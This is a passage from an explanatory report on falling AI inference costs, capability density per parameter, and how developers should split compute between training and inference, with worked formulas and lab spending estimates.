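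The measured price decline depends heavily on which models are counted. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model instead of only the best bargains, prices for a given science score fell by a factor of just 1.2 a year, less than chips alone improved. They suggest that the developers of the other models were aiming for speed or other abilities. The threefold rate therefore applies to a buyer who always switches to the best bargain.

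### Why prices don't separate the techniques

The remaining factor of three includes distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, but also better training data and anything else that makes a model cheaper at a given score. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Dividing Epoch AI's factor of 13 by 1.49 to remove hardware gains would leave about 9, which includes a similar mixture of causes as well as changes in profit margins.

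Gundlach and colleagues directly compared one technique, mixture-of-experts, with dense designs. Among open models, mixture-of-experts models were usually the cheapest way to reach moderate and high science scores, while dense models were cheapest for the lowest scores. But the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had better data and training, so the researchers don't claim that the design caused the difference.

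*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) estimates what the lowest cost of a correct answer would have been if a class of models had never existed. Lightweight models mattered most for basic arithmetic, large models for questions that need knowledge, and reasoning models for difficult mathematics. But a lightweight model may owe its low cost to overtraining, distillation or both, so these estimates don't separate the effects of the techniques either.

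At a decline of 3.2-fold a year, prices would take 2.3 to 3.7 years to fall by the combined saving of 14- to 77-fold. The four techniques are therefore large enough to account for several years of the observed decline, although that doesn't show that they did. They also can't sustain an annual rate of decline indefinitely. A developer who has gone from 16 bits to four can't save the same factor again and would have to find the next year's saving elsewhere.

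Cheaper inference does not by itself raise the number of copies a training run supports. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the threefold decline in inference costs is close to the rate at which pretraining has become more efficient. If training a model to a given ability and running it both come to need a third as much compute, each unit of compute supports three times as many copies, but the training run uses a third as many units, so the number of copies per training run stays the same.

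### Capability per parameter

*Densing Law of LLMs*, a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Tsinghua University researchers, measures efficiency without using prices. It estimates how many parameters a model from a reference family would need to match a given model's test scores, then divides this number by that model's actual parameter count to get its density. A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Among open models, density doubled about every three months, which is a 16-fold increase per year.

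Meta's models show how such a rate can arise. Llama 3 8B came out nine months after Llama 2 70B and scored about 3 points lower on MMLU. If we treat these scores as equal, density rose almost ninefold, doubling about every three months. But the doubling time depends on which model we start from. Chinchilla, which also has 70 billion parameters, had already done about as well as Llama 3 8B in early 2022. Over the 25 months between those two models, density doubled about every eight months.

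Density also rises when a developer uses more training compute. Llama 3 8B was trained on seven times as much text as Llama 2 70B, and the measure counts the whole improvement as higher density. For dense models with equal scores, doubling the density doubles the number of copies the same chips can run. But density doesn't account for the compute used to train the smaller model, the number of bits per weight, or the length of the answers.

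Density is measured with widely used tests, so it is vulnerable to contamination, in which test questions or close variants get into the training data. In Meta's experiment with practice questions, the 8B model gained far more than the 405B one. Contamination may therefore make small models look denser without making them more useful. If it became more common over time, it would also make density appear to grow faster than it did. Researchers at Tsinghua University credit the growth to better model design, training algorithms and data processing, but don't say how much each contributed.

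### Why training and inference budgets should be similar

Falling costs also affect how much training a developer should do, since that depends on how much they expect the model to be used. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, argued that developers should spend similar amounts of compute on training and inference.

Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 units to run it. If ten times the training compute allows the same quality with a tenth of the inference compute, the developer can use 10 units for each instead, and the total falls from 101 units to 20.

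The general rule follows from a small change. Let T be the training compute and I the compute for all of the model's use. Suppose that adding 1% to T lets the developer cut I by c% at the same quality. The extra training costs T/100 and saves cI/100. At the cheapest split the two are equal:

T = cI

The developer should divide compute equally between training and inference if c = 1, and put two-thirds into training if c = 2. Erdil points out that the two budgets differ by more than a factor of ten only if c is below 0.1 or above 10, and he finds no evidence for values that extreme.

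Sardana and colleagues' calculation for Llama 3 8B is a special case in which overtraining is the only way to save inference compute. By the replicated formula, that model's size makes sense if its lifetime use takes about 4.2 times as much compute as its training, so c is 0.24. Once a model is that small, overtraining alone justifies using much less compute for training than for inference. Using equal compute for training and inference requires other savings that still take little compute to obtain, such as distillation or reinforcement learning that shortens a model's answers.

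Erdil says his argument is most likely to fail if developers have used up every method of trading training for inference, because they could then only keep paying for inference. He also assumes that developers can predict demand, and he leaves out memory bandwidth limits and the lower price of compute bought later.

### How laboratories divide their compute

The available spending figures don't show whether the rule holds, because the result depends on what counts as training. Longterm Wiki summarises an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $2 billion on inference. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI takes its figure of $4.1 billion for research and development from press reports and estimates $2.7 billion for inference from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%.

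Epoch AI estimates that only about 12% of research compute at the Chinese developer MiniMax goes into final training runs, excluding the Hailuo models, and says OpenAI's share is similar. The last column of the table uses 12% for both OpenAI and Anthropic, although Anthropic's share may differ.

| Company and year | Research and development | Inference | Research divided by inference | Final training runs divided by inference |
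|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.5 | 0.2 |

Both ways of counting keep the ratio within about a factor of five of equality, consistent with Erdil's rule. Neither is quite right, because experiments that lead to more efficient models belong on the training side of the trade-off, but much research spending goes into experiments for models the company has not yet sold. Those models may serve far more users than the current ones, so a fast-growing company will spend more on research than its present inference justifies.

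The split may also have changed since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than the $6.8 billion for research and inference combined in all of 2025.

### When output grows faster than compute

A related model from Epoch AI asks how much more work a developer gets from more chips. It makes two assumptions. Doubling the inference compute doubles the output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. And a developer can divide the training compute by any number x and keep the same output by multiplying the inference compute by x^c, where c is the same exchange rate as before. Choosing x = T reduces the training compute to one unit, which shows that

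output ∝ I × T^c

If c is 1, doubling either budget doubles the output, and doubling both makes it four times as large.

The model also reproduces Erdil's rule. For a fixed T + I, output is highest when T = cI, the same split that minimises T + I for a given output.

Epoch AI then imagines an economy in which AI systems make more chips. Each doubling of the number of chips eventually doubles training compute, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^c, so growth keeps accelerating. The example assumes that chips never wear out and that output always rises in proportion to the number of AI workers. Trammell's argument that researchers may be unable to divide up their work applies to the second assumption.

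The trade-off cannot continue forever, since no amount of training will let a model produce a token with less than about one FLOP. But it only has to hold while training and inference stay within a certain ratio of each other and more training still improves the work. Within those limits, output grows faster than compute.

### Copies per training run as demand grows

Both arguments lead to predictions about how a developer should respond to growing demand for work of a fixed quality. The table shows the cheapest response when demand rises a hundredfold.

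| Exchange rate | Training compute | Compute per token | Copies per unit of compute | Copies per training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 10 times as much | a tenth | 10 times as many | 100 times as many |
| c = 0.24 | 41 times as much | 1/2.4 | 2.4 times as many | 100 times as many |

(The calculation assumes that answers stay the same length and that the exchange rate stays constant.)

The number of copies a training run can support rises in proportion to demand, whatever the exchange rate is. If extra training greatly reduces the compute needed for inference, the model becomes much more efficient, but otherwise most of the increase comes from a larger training run. With c = 1, the training compute could produce as many tokens as the model will write in its lifetime, so a developer who expects to run a million copies for a year should train with enough compute to run them for that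 long.

If all the training is on text, the 3D identity requires the amount of text to grow in proportion to demand as well. In early 2024 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Erdil compared this with a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training such a model takes as much compute as 30 trillion tokens of use, which is close to OpenAI's yearly total.

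By October 2025 Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI was 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 6,900 trillion a year. A single model serving all of these tokens would need 2,300 trillion training tokens for its training compute to match a year of inference compute (c = 1). That is nearly eight times Epoch AI's central estimate of usable public text. Even at c = 0.24 the model would need about 550 trillion. OpenAI spreads its use over several models, which reduces the mismatch for each model only if each trains on different text or reuses the same text. A developer without enough text has to put the extra compute into reinforcement learning, generated text or larger teachers, or let inference take a larger share of the budget than it would under the rule.
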